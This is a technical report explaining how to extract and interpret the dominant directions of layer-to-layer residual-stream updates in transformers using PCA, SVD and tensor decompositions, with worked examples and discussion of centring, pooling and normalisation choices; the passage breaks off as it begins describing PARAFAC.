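# Extracting and interpreting the dominant modes of representation change across transformer layers

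## What is a mode of representation change?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta often used in this literature, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so each token's vector moves through a 4,096-dimensional space in 32 steps.

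A text of three thousand tokens therefore yields almost a hundred thousand steps, far too many to inspect one by one. A mode of representation change summarises them with a direction in that space, or a small group of directions, along which many of the steps move together. If a few modes accounted for most of the movement, we might be able to describe what the layers do in terms of those modes. Whether this is a reasonable hope depends on how we find the directions and what we claim about them.

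### The residual stream and the layer update

Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions by computing, for each token, a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the "residual stream" and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

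Write h(l,t) for the residual-stream vector at position t as it enters layer l. Most current models are "pre-norm", meaning that each block rescales its own copy of the input and leaves the running total alone. For such models Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measure the contribution of a layer as the difference between the vector after it and the vector before it. In the notation used here:

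D(l,t) = h(l+1,t) − h(l,t) = attention output + MLP output

This difference is the layer update. The MLP term on the right depends on the attention term, because attention adds its output to the vector before the MLP block receives it.

Adding up the updates of all L layers at one position makes every intermediate vector cancel:

D(0,t) + D(1,t) + … + D(L−1,t) = h(L,t) − h(0,t)

Here h(0,t) is the embedding, the token's vector before any layer has acted. The final vector is thus the embedding plus everything the layers added. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) splits this sum more finely, with a separate term for each feed-forward block and for each of the heads that work in parallel within an attention block. A mode that stands out among whole-layer updates may not stand out among the outputs of single heads, so the modes a study finds can depend on how it splits the sum.

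The equation also depends on the architecture. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the attention and MLP terms may themselves include a normalisation step. In a model that normalises the running total after each addition, the difference h(l+1,t) − h(l,t) can still be calculated, but it no longer equals the sum of the attention and MLP outputs.

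### Why study changes as well as states

Much of what researchers know about how representations evolve comes from comparing states, the vectors h(l,t). *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) estimated how much information the vector at each layer holds about the input token and about the token to be predicted. In left-to-right language models, information about the input token fell with depth, while information about the token to be predicted rose. These results describe change, but they come from states, which include what earlier layers wrote, rather than from updates, which hold only what one layer added. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it.

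Results can differ greatly depending on whether one studies the states themselves or the changes between them. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear map to predict each layer's states from those of the layer before. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fit was about 0.99 across models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. When they subtracted the incoming state and predicted only the change, the fit was markedly worse. Part of their explanation is that each block adds little to the incoming state, which makes the next state easy to predict whatever the block did.

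*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) calculates how similar accumulation alone can make the states after different layers. It considers an idealised network in which the updates of different layers are uncorrelated and equally large. It measures similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares the vectors of two layers over the same inputs and ranges from 0 to 1. In this network, the similarity between the states after layer l and a later layer m is l/m. The states after layers 31 and 32 would therefore have a similarity of 0.97, even though the last update is uncorrelated with every earlier one. The paper then combines all these similarities into an "effective depth", roughly the number of distinguishable states. For the idealised network with L layers, the effective depth is 2L/(L+1), which is always below two.

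Subtracting neighbouring states still leaves some redundancy. Fifteen of the sixteen real models that Gahtan and colleagues measured fell below the idealised value, largely because real updates are correlated. The similarity between updates at neighbouring layers averaged 0.81 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.60 in Qwen3.5-27B. This gives only mild support to the idea that layers share a few modes, because the measurements use vectors averaged over whole passages and the similarity measure ignores rotations. Two layers can therefore score high even when their updates point in quite different directions.

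One can also compare an update with the state it is added to. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between the two vectors in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. They interpreted a cosine near zero as writing something new, a negative one as erasing existing content and a positive one as strengthening it. After a short positive phase near the bottom, the layers in the first half mostly tended to erase. Around the middle, the sign changed sharply and the layers began to strengthen. At the same point, the updates became smaller relative to the residual stream, and they grew again only in the last few layers. In an appendix with plots for Qwen, Phi, Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia models, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes a similar late decline in size and a growing alignment with the stream, after middle layers whose updates are nearly at right angles to it. Interpreting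 the cosine as writing or erasing is rough. Csordás and colleagues point out that an update that strengthens one feature and writes another gives a positive cosine, which does not reveal the new feature.

Treating layers as steps predates this work. The rule "new state equals old state plus a function of the old state" has the form of Euler's method, which follows a differential equation in small steps, so one can read depth in a residual network as time. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, cite a 2019 paper by Lu and colleagues that treats tokens as particles moving through space. They call the length of the update its velocity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the velocity stayed fairly constant in the early layers and rose most steeply in the last third. The shrinking updates in the 70B model don't necessarily contradict this, because they were measured relative to the length of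 the stream, which grows quickly with depth. A more serious limit of the analogy is that each layer of a transformer has its own weights, whereas a simple physical system obeys the same law at every moment. Dynamic mode decomposition takes the analogy further by fitting a single linear map from each layer's states to the next layer's. Its modes are properties of that map and can differ from the directions of greatest variance.

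### How the singular value decomposition finds directions

To find modes from variance, one chooses a set of layers and token positions and writes each update as a row of the update matrix. A thousand positions at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B give 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers. Each row is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and together the points form a cloud. One usually centres the cloud at zero first.

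The singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds the direction along which the cloud spreads furthest. Next it finds, among all directions at right angles to that one, the direction of greatest remaining spread, and it goes on in this way until it has used up the dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same operation on a centred cloud. In symbols, the centred matrix X becomes

X = U Σ Vᵀ

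The columns of V are the directions, which are unit vectors. The singular values on the diagonal of Σ measure how far the updates spread along each direction. Each entry of UΣ is a score, the coefficient of one update on one mode. Its magnitude is how far a given token moved along that direction at a given layer, and its sign shows which way the token moved.

For example, suppose a model produces four two-dimensional updates, (5, 10), (11, 2), (−11, −2) and (−5, −10), whose mean is zero. Their direction of greatest spread is (0.8, 0.6), and their scores on it are 10, 10, −10 and −10. Their scores on the perpendicular direction, (−0.6, 0.8), are 5, −5, 5 and −5. The squared lengths of the updates add up to 500, and the first direction accounts for 400 of this, so its explained variance is 80 per cent. Keeping only this direction would replace both (5, 10) and (11, 2) with (8, 6), which preserves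 what they share but loses the difference between them.

The same arithmetic works on states, and most published examples apply it to them. Fernando and Guitchounts stacked the residual-stream vectors from before every attention and MLP block into one matrix, centred it and kept the first two components. Those components describe where the vectors lie. If the embeddings of two groups of tokens lie far apart and no layer changes that distance, the gap could dominate the components of the states but would be absent from the components of the updates.

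### What the word "mode" can claim

Suppose the leading direction of an update matrix has high scores mainly at tokens that end a sentence. Three different things might be called a mode here.

The statistical claim is that much of the variance of the updates lies along this direction. The decomposition gives this share, which still has to be checked on other text and against what noise would produce. The descriptive claim is that the scores follow a nameable property of the input, here the end of a sentence. Testing it requires comparing the scores with that property on text that wasn't used to choose the label. The mechanistic claim is that identifiable parts of the model, perhaps two particular attention heads, write along the direction, and that intervening along it changes the output as predicted, for instance by making the next word less likely to be capitalized. Supporting this claim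 requires an experiment on the running model.

Evidence for the statistical claim is only weak evidence for the mechanistic one. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected the states in the middle blocks of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, onto their leading principal components and ran the rest of the model on the result. Eight components held about 95 per cent of the variance, but keeping only those eight raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. With 256 components, which held about 99.9 per cent of the variance, perplexity was still 145. Later layers can therefore depend heavily on directions in which the states barely vary, though this doesn't show that the leading components are unused. The study is also small, with 8,192 tokens for fitting and 16 held-out samples, and it tested states, so its results may not apply to updates.

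For updates, the nearest evidence comes from *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (He, Zhang and Yan, 2026). They split each block's output into a lengthwise part, which lies along the incoming vector and only lengthens or shortens it, and a turning part, which is at right angles to the vector and turns it. The lengthwise part was substantial in the models they examined. When they rescaled the two parts separately in Qwen3-1.7B, in all layers at once, changes to the lengthwise part did far less harm. Removing the turning part raised perplexity by tens of thousands of points for attention and by millions for the MLP blocks. This is hardly surprising, since a model without the turning part can do little except rescale its vectors. The result for the lengthwise part is more informative, because it means that a sizeable share of an update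 may matter little to the output. However, the incoming vector differs from token to token, so the lengthwise part is not a mode in the sense used here.

A mode may describe how representations change without revealing the mechanism the model uses. Research on probes has run into a similar problem. Probes are small classifiers trained to recover properties such as part of speech from a model's internal vectors. Yoo (2026) notes in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* that this research showed a probe may succeed even when the model doesn't use the property it recovers. Scores on a mode might likewise track the ends of sentences perfectly even if no later layer responds to those scores.

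Although the final vector is the sum of the updates, removing a mode from one update does not simply subtract that amount from the final vector. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains why. Adding a vector to the stream at some layer changes the input to the later layers, whose attention, normalisation and MLP steps are non-linear. All the later updates change, and the update matrix, which comes from an undisturbed run, no longer describes them.

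Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how far each later update departed from its normal value. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although those layers still mattered for the prediction. Treating the total as a plain sum is therefore a better approximation late in that model than early, and a test of a mode in the lower layers has to account for changes in the updates of all the layers above.

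## How are the leading components of activation differences computed?

Extracting modes from layer updates takes a trained model, some text and standard linear algebra. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the texts, the layers and the token positions.
2. Run the model on the texts and record the residual stream before and after each chosen layer.
3. Subtract the earlier vector from the later one to get the rows of the update matrix.
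4. Subtract the mean update from every row and, if the analysis calls for it, rescale the rows.
5. Compute the covariance matrix of the rows and find its eigenvectors, or apply a singular value decomposition to the rows directly.
6. Return the directions, the score of every update on each direction, the explained variance and the mean from step 4.

Call the centred matrix X, with n rows and d columns. The covariance matrix is XᵀX/n, a table of d by d numbers that shows how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvectors are the columns of V in X = UΣVᵀ, and the scores are XV. The eigenvalues of XᵀX, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on from the largest down, are the squared singular values. The explained variance of the first k modes is

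(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses this cumulative share to count how many components of a single layer's activations are needed to reach a chosen threshold. Choosing how many to keep is a separate problem, because noise also produces components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists PCA's requirement that directions be perpendicular as a limitation, because the features a model uses may correlate or partly overlap.

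### A worked example, with and without centring

Suppose a model produces four two-dimensional updates: (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). They add up to zero, so centring leaves them as they are. Then

XᵀX = [10 8; 8 10]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Each 10 is the sum of one coordinate's squares, and the 8 is the sum of the products of the two coordinates. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (18, 18), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2). The eigenvalues are therefore 18 and 2. The leading direction is (1, 1)/√2, and it explains 18/20, or 90 per cent, of the variance. The four scores on it are about 2.12, 2.12, −2.12 and −2.12. Some software divides the matrix by n or by n − 1 first, which changes the eigenvalues but not the directions or the shares.

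Now suppose the layer also moves every token by the same amount, (10, 0). The rows become (12, 1), (11, 2), (8, −1) and (9, −2). If one skips centring, the matrix is

XᵀX = [410 8; 8 10]

with eigenvalues of about 410.2 and 9.8. The leading direction is now about (0.9998, 0.02), almost exactly the first axis, and it takes about 98 per cent of the total squared size. (This is no longer explained variance, because variance means spread around the mean.) The second direction has to be perpendicular to the first, so it lies almost along the second axis. The diagonal pattern that the four updates share no longer appears in either direction. Subtracting the mean row, (10, 0), brings it back.

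The constant drift may still affect the model's computation, since it is added to every token's activation. A single vector, the mean, describes it completely, so the procedure returns the mean alongside the modes.

### Which activations to record

A transformer layer has several points where activations can be recorded. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) records the residual stream before the attention block, after adding the attention output, and after adding the MLP output. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) uses the same three points in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B to measure effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads. The choice of point can affect the result even within one layer. At the layer the paper calls the bottleneck, attention raised the stream's effective rank by about 5 per cent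 on average, and the MLP block lowered it by about 7 per cent. The recording points also determine which update is computed. For example, subtracting the vector after attention from the vector after the MLP block gives only the MLP output, not the whole layer update.

Precision matters more for differences than for states. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a layer that adds 0.02 to a coordinate of 10 leaves the stored value unchanged. Recording the attention and MLP outputs and adding them in 32-bit arithmetic is safer than subtracting two stored states.

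The components also depend on the choice of text and token positions. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) keeps only the final token of each prompt. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, kept every token from every layer while six models worked through short puzzles, such as finding an antonym from five examples. Thirty components explained between 40 and 90 per cent of the variance in the states. But their prompts all repeat one question-and-answer template, which may account for part of this concentration, so ordinary text could well need more components.

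*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how much text is enough. The paper decomposes the attention outputs of one layer of Llama 3.1 8B five times, with a different 10 million tokens each time. No singular value had a standard deviation above 0.5 per cent of its mean, so the spectrum is stable with samples of this size. The directions can be less stable when two neighbouring singular values are close. Counting tokens can also exaggerate the size of a sample, because positions within one document tend to have similar activations, so many short passages are better than a few long ones.

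### Memory and time

Consider a million token positions in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 columns and 32 layers. Keeping every update in memory is expensive, but one doesn't need to. For each layer it is enough to keep three running totals: the number of updates n, their sum s, and the sum S of the products x xᵀ, where x is one update written as a column. At the end,

covariance = S/n − (s/n)(s/n)ᵀ

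After the model processes a batch of text, one adds the batch's contribution to these totals and discards the updates. If the drift is large compared with the spread, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so the totals should be kept in 64-bit precision.

| Quantity, for a million positions | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for all updates, 32-bit | 16 GB | 524 GB |
| Memory for the covariance, 64-bit | 0.13 GB | 4.3 GB |
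| Operations to build the covariance | 3.4 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Operations for a randomised SVD, 60 columns, two passes | 1.0 × 10¹² | 3.1 × 10¹³ |

On a processor that sustains 20 trillion operations a second, building all 32 covariance matrices takes about a minute. Running the model itself takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, or thirteen minutes at the same rate. Finding the eigenvectors takes several hundred billion operations per layer, which takes seconds. The directions are known only after the first run finishes, so computing the scores requires either a second run or stored updates from the first. Fifty scores for each of the 32 million updates take up 6.4 GB.

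A randomised SVD avoids forming the covariance matrix. To find 50 modes, one multiplies X by a random matrix with, say, 60 columns. Each column of the product is a random mixture of the columns of X, and the strongest directions contribute most to it. One then finds a matrix Q whose 60 perpendicular columns span the same space as the product's columns. The matrix QᵀX has only 60 rows, and its ordinary SVD gives close approximations to the leading modes of X.

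The randomised approximation is good when the singular values fall off quickly. Otherwise, improving it takes further passes through the data. The values probably don't fall off quickly here, at least for the MLP part of the updates. Wang and colleagues found that every singular value of the MLP output in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B exceeded 1 per cent of the largest. Since each pass means reading 524 GB or running the model again, the running covariance is usually the better choice at this width. The randomised method makes more sense for much wider rows. Placing all 32 updates of a token side by side, as some three-way methods do, gives rows of 131,072 numbers, and their covariance matrix would take up 137 GB.

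### One decomposition per layer or one for all

Decomposing each layer separately finds the most important directions in that layer. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this method to states. Because each layer then has its own axes, a score of 3 on the first component of layer 10 has no fixed relation to a score of 3 on the first component of layer 11. The paper therefore uses canonical correlation analysis to compare the components of nearby layers.

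Pooling the rows from all layers gives a common set of axes, so we can follow a token's score from layer to layer. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* pools states this way, and its plots show each prompt's path as a smooth curve ordered by depth.

Pooling updates across layers gives the most weight to the layers that make the largest changes. PCA counts squared lengths, so an update ten times as long has a hundred times the weight. If 31 layers produce updates of length 1 and the last layer produces updates of length 10, the last layer supplies 100/131, or 76 per cent, of the total squared length, and the leading modes will mostly describe that layer. This is a realistic worry for Llama 3.1 8B, where Fernando and Guitchounts found that updates lengthen sharply in the last third of the layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports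 a similar difficulty after training one sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary of directions, on the states of every layer. It suggests that the growing size of the changes may have made meaningful variables harder to find.

Pooling also complicates centring. Suppose one layer produces the four updates from the worked example with a drift of (10, 0), and another produces the same four with a drift of (−10, 0). The mean of all eight rows is zero, so subtracting it does nothing, and the leading direction is again almost the first axis, with 98 per cent. Subtracting each layer's own mean restores the diagonal. In general, when every layer contributes equally many rows,

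pooled covariance = average covariance within layers + covariance of the layers' mean updates

Removing only the overall mean keeps both terms, so the leading modes may mainly distinguish one layer from another. Removing each layer's mean keeps only the first term, which describes how tokens differ within a layer. The second term is useful for studying how the work of layers changes with depth, but not for studying how the model treats different tokens. Keeping separate running totals for each layer allows both versions to be computed from one run.

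*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* decomposes the states of each example separately, then averages the ordered singular values over examples and three training runs. This differs from pooling the states of all examples into one decomposition. Suppose the vectors of one text vary only along the first axis and those of another vary equally strongly along the second. Each text has all its variance in one direction, so the average spectrum does too, but a pooled decomposition would split the variance equally between two directions. An averaged spectrum therefore shows how concentrated the variance typically is within a text, but not whether different texts share any directions.

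### Raw or rescaled updates

Rescaling every update to unit length gives them all the same weight. Adding two long updates, (0, 20) and (0, −20), to the four in the worked example shows the effect. Without rescaling, the leading direction is about (0.01, 1) and explains 99 per cent of the variance, so two of the six rows determine the result. With rescaling, it is about (0.48, 0.87) and explains 81 per cent, and the diagonal pattern of the other four rows has some influence again.

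Rescaling discards size, so a token that a layer hardly changes counts as much as one it transforms. If the tiny change was mostly rounding error, rescaling magnifies that error. Lee and Vijayan scaled each state to unit length before centring the columns. In the reverse order, the rows would generally no longer average to zero, and part of the drift could return.

A compromise is to divide all of a layer's updates by their root-mean-square length. This stops late layers from dominating a pool and preserves the differences between tokens within each layer. Some statistical software can also standardise each column so that every coordinate has the same variance. That makes sense for measurements in different units, such as height and weight. But the axes of the residual stream have no special meaning in principle, so standardising them would make the leading directions depend on an arbitrary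 choice of axes.

### Whole layers, or attention and MLP apart

A layer update is the sum of an attention output A and an MLP output M, so its covariance has four terms:

Cov(A + M) = Cov(A) + Cov(M) + Cov(A, M) + Cov(M, A)

The last two terms are the cross terms, which measure how the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks vary together. If the MLP block tends to cancel the attention block's output along some direction, that direction can be prominent in both separate decompositions but almost absent from the joint one. A direction can also be stronger in the sum than in either part if the two blocks reinforce each other.

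The parts also differ in shape. Wang and colleagues centred each kind of output and computed its effective rank. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and take

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The effective rank equals d for a cloud that spreads equally in all d directions and 1 for a cloud on a line. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60 per cent of the full dimension, compared with around 90 per cent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the matrix that maps the heads' combined output into the residual stream, because this matrix shrinks some directions. MLP outputs also had a higher effective rank than attention outputs in every case that the paper's appendix lists for other models and datasets. The residual stream's effective rank was not always higher. In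 Qwen3-8B on computer code, it was 2,000, compared with 2,410 for attention outputs.

*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) splits attention further into heads, in models that process images. On average, the first component explained around half of a head's variance in the early layers and around a tenth in the late ones. These shares do not carry over to whole layers, because a head works in a smaller space before its output enters the residual stream. Even if a head and a layer each spread their variance equally over all their directions, the first component would explain a larger share for the head.

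### The first token

The first position of a text often has a much longer residual-stream vector than the other positions because a few of its coordinates are extremely large. Researchers call these coordinates massive activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first component of Llama 3.1 8B's states held 97 per cent of the variance with the first position included and 3 per cent without it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7 per cent without the first position, so excluding that position does not solve the problem for every model.

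The large values should affect updates differently from states. Early MLP blocks write these values into the residual stream, which carries them to later layers. Subtracting a layer's input from its output cancels them if the layer leaves them unchanged, so they should appear mainly in the updates of layers that write or remove them. They could dominate a pooled decomposition of those updates. This follows from the arithmetic, but Delisle and Tan's figures don't test it because they describe states.

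Wang and colleagues dropped vectors by length instead of position, excluding those whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream then had an effective rank of about 3,600 out of 4,096. The excluded outliers probably explain part of the apparent conflict with a first component that holds 97 per cent of the variance of the same model's states at a similar depth. The measures also differ. Effective rank uses the singular values while explained variance uses their squares, so effective rank can be high even when one direction dominates the variance. If one direction held 97 per cent of the variance and the other 4,095 shared the rest equally, the effective rank would still be about 2,750, or two thirds of the maximum.

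### Before or after normalisation

Each block of a pre-norm model reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, and one can record these copies instead of the stream itself. However, subtracting one copy from the next does not give the layer update. Suppose the state is (10, 0), the update is (5, 0), and normalisation scales vectors to length 1. The states before and after the layer both normalise to (1, 0), so the difference between the copies is zero even though the layer has lengthened the vector by half. If the update is (0, 5) instead, the difference is about (−0.11, 0.45), whose first component is nonzero even though the update's first component is zero.

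Normalising first therefore removes the lengthwise part of the update that He and colleagues measured. This choice is defensible because the blocks receive only the normalised copy of the stream. But the differences no longer add up to the final vector, and any learned rescaling in the normalisation step may differ between layers. Mixing the two conventions is an error, and an easy one to make, because some software returns the last layer's state only after the final normalisation, so the last difference subtracts a raw vector from a normalised one.

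### Layer differences and contrast differences

Research on concept directions also applies PCA to differences between activations, but it compares prompts instead of layers. For example, one might record the layer 15 state at the last token of "The film was wonderful, I thought" and of "The film was awful, I thought", then subtract one from the other. Repeating this for a hundred pairs of sentences gives a hundred differences, and their common direction may be how the model represents praise.

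The two kinds of difference are related. Write c(l) for the contrast between prompts a and b as they enter layer l, and D for their updates at a given position. Then

c(l+1) = c(l) + Dₐ(l) − D_b(l)

A contrast is thus the sum of the differences between the two prompts' updates over all earlier layers, plus any difference between their embeddings. Anything a layer adds equally to both prompts cancels out. Layer updates include this shared movement, and we can't tell from them alone what separates praise from criticism.

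Centring can also remove the difference the researcher is looking for. Suppose the four rows with the drift, (12, 1), (11, 2), (8, −1) and (9, −2), are contrasts, each computed as praise minus criticism. Their mean, (10, 0), is then the difference that all the pairs have in common. Subtracting it would leave a leading component that describes how the pairs differ from each other. For contrasts in a fixed order, the researcher therefore uses the mean itself or skips centring.

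PCA can be an unreliable way to find a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a benchmark in which PCA did worse than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders, at both detecting concepts and steering a model's output. The review also notes that PCA can beat sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating information inside a model.

### Why the components of updates are not those of states

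It might seem that one could find the modes of change by decomposing the states before and after a layer and comparing the results. The covariances show why this fails. Let H be the state entering a layer, H′ the state leaving it, and D = H′ − H the update. Then

Cov(D) = Cov(H′) + Cov(H) − Cov(H′, H) − Cov(H, H′)

The first two terms are the covariances of each layer's states, and decomposing the two layers separately would use only these. The last two are the cross terms, which measure how the state after the layer varies with the state before it for the same token. The cross terms are large because most of the incoming state is still present in the layer's output.

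Suppose, for example, that the incoming states have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The layer leaves the first coordinate unchanged and adds to the second an independent amount with a variance of 4. The outgoing states then have variances of 100 and 5, so the leading component is the first axis both before and after the layer. The covariances between incoming and outgoing states are 100 and 1, so the variance of the update is 100 + 100 − 200 = 0 along the first axis and 5 + 1 − 2 = 4 along the second. All the variation in the update is therefore along the second axis, which accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variance of the states.

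The leading components of updates and states can also coincide. Suppose the same layer also lengthens every incoming vector by 30 per cent. The update then contains 0.3H, which adds 0.09 × 100 = 9 to its variance along the first axis and 0.09 along the second. The first axis becomes the update's leading component, with 69 per cent of the variance. The parts of updates parallel to the incoming vectors, which He and colleagues measured, could therefore make the leading modes of updates resemble those of states, although the amount of lengthening in real models varies from token to token. Comparing both decompositions on the same tokens would show whether this has happened.

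Both decompositions differ from one based on fitted maps. Yoo fitted a separate linear map around each sampled token to predict the next layer's states, and found that layer updates in several small models lay almost entirely within the span of each map's few leading singular vectors. Because these vectors may differ from one token to the next, the result does not establish that a small set of modes would account for all the updates together.

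## How can layers and token positions be kept apart in one decomposition?

Each row of an update matrix belongs to a particular layer and token position, but the SVD makes no use of those labels. Shuffling the rows changes neither the covariance matrix nor the directions. To make use of the labels, we can arrange the updates in an array with four indices:

D(p, l, t, i)

Here p is the prompt, l the layer, t the token position and i the coordinate in the residual stream. A hundred prompts of 50 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B give an array of 100 × 32 × 50 × 4,096 numbers. Flattening merges the first three indices into one to give an update matrix with 160,000 rows.

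One can still sort the scores by layer and position after flattening, but these labels don't influence which directions the SVD finds. Studies differ in how much they flatten. *Transformers learn factored representations*, for example, merges sequences and positions but analyzes one layer at a time.

Suppose a model with two layers, two positions and two coordinates has two modes. The first has the direction (1, 0), a strength of 2 in layer 1 and 1 in layer 2, and the same sign at both positions. The second has the direction (0.6, 0.8), a strength of 1 in layer 1 and 2 in layer 2, and opposite signs at the two positions. Adding them gives these updates:

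| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (2.6, 0.8) | (1.4, −0.8) |
| Layer 2 | (2.2, 1.6) | (−0.2, −1.6) |

To keep the example simple, we apply an SVD to the four rows without centring them. It returns the directions (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). The first accounts for 80 per cent of the total squared size, but neither is one of the two directions we started with, because an SVD always returns perpendicular directions and the original two are not perpendicular.

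Pooling can also hide a layer that behaves unlike the others. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) fitted one linear map per topic to all the layer-to-layer steps of Qwen2.5-3B. This method maps between states rather than decomposing updates, but it pools layers in the same way. The maps explained 0.91 of the variance per step on average. They explained about 0.99 for most of the middle layers but scored −0.04 on the first step, slightly worse than predicting a vector of zeros.

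### Subtracting averages

The simplest remedy extends the subtraction of layer means to token positions:

D(p,l,t) = m + a(l) + b(t) + R(p,l,t)

The vector m is the average of all updates, a(l) is the average for layer l minus m, and b(t) is the average for position t minus m. One then applies the SVD to the remainder R.

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, did this for states, one layer at a time. Their two labels were the position t and the context c, meaning the passage of text:

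h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t)

Here μ is the overall average, pos(t) is what position t adds on average across passages, and ctx(c) is what passage c adds on average across positions. These terms were calculated from 6,400 passages for GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2. The position averages lay close to a subspace of roughly 9 to 13 dimensions. Neighbouring positions had similar averages, so the averages often formed a spiral when plotted in order. The context averages clustered by document.

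The position term was much larger in some models than in others. Song and Zhong divided the largest singular value of the position averages by that of the centred states. On web text, this ratio averaged 0.84 across the layers of GPT-2 but only 0.14 in Llama 2. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token before the first layer, while Llama 2 encodes position within every attention block.

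Song and Zhong also describe the position and context terms as nearly perpendicular, which fits GPT-2 better than Llama 2. The cosine similarity they used to measure overlap was 0.05 for GPT-2 on web text and 0.19 for Llama 2, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors.

These results are for states, not updates. Because averaging is linear, the position term of a layer's updates is pos(t) after the layer minus pos(t) before it. A large position term in the states can therefore be absent from the updates if the layers only pass it along. GPT-2's early layers probably do more than that. The average length of its vectors grew about elevenfold in the first layer while the ratio for the position term stayed close to 1, which suggests that the layer itself added much of the term.

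Subtracting separate averages for layers and positions can't remove an effect that occurs at only one combination of the two. Suppose one coordinate of the average update is 8 at layer 2, position 2, and zero at the other three combinations. The overall average is 2, and the layer and position terms are each −2 or +2. Subtracting all three leaves 2, −2, −2 and 2, so a single exceptional update now affects all four combinations. The massive activations that an early layer writes at the first token are one such effect. Song and Zhong avoided the most obvious case by leaving out the first token.

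A more thorough version subtracts a separate average for every pair of layer and position. In the example with 100 prompts, this requires 1,600 average vectors, each calculated from 100 updates. This leaves only differences between prompts and removes the patterns across layers and positions that we might want to describe.

### Tucker decomposition

Instead of subtracting those patterns, the Tucker decomposition describes them. Take the updates of one prompt, or the average over several prompts with the same wording, so that the array has only three indices. The decomposition is

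X(l,t,i) ≈ Σ G(a,b,c) A(l,a) B(t,b) V(i,c)

where the sum runs over a, b and c. Each column of A is a layer profile, such as "weak early and strong late". Each column of B is a position profile, and each column of V is a direction in the residual stream. The small array G, called the core, holds the strength with which each layer profile, position profile and direction occur together. (The literature on such arrays calls each index a "mode", which has nothing to do with the modes in this report.)

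A, B and V can have different numbers of columns. For example, four layer profiles, five position profiles and 20 directions describe the updates at 32 layers and 50 positions of Llama 3.1 8B with about 83,000 numbers instead of 6.6 million. One common method flattens the array in a different way for each set of columns. For the layer profiles, it arranges the array into 32 rows, each containing all the updates of one layer, and applies the SVD. It finds the position profiles and the directions in the same way, with one row per position and one row per coordinate, respectively.

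Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that the Tucker decomposition of a three-way array reduces to a truncated SVD when only one index is compressed. So PCA on a flattened update matrix is the special case of the Tucker decomposition that compresses the coordinates but not the layers or positions.

Tucker factors are not unique, because multiplying V by any invertible matrix and applying the inverse to the core leaves the reconstructed array unchanged. Requiring perpendicular columns limits this freedom but does not generally remove it. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the individual factor vectors and core values are not directly interpretable. The columns of V still span the same subspace, however, so we can use Tucker to find which subspace the updates occupy, but not to pick out single directions within it.

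### PARAFAC

PARAFAC, also known as CP decomposition, gives each mode exactly one layer profile, one position profile and one direction:

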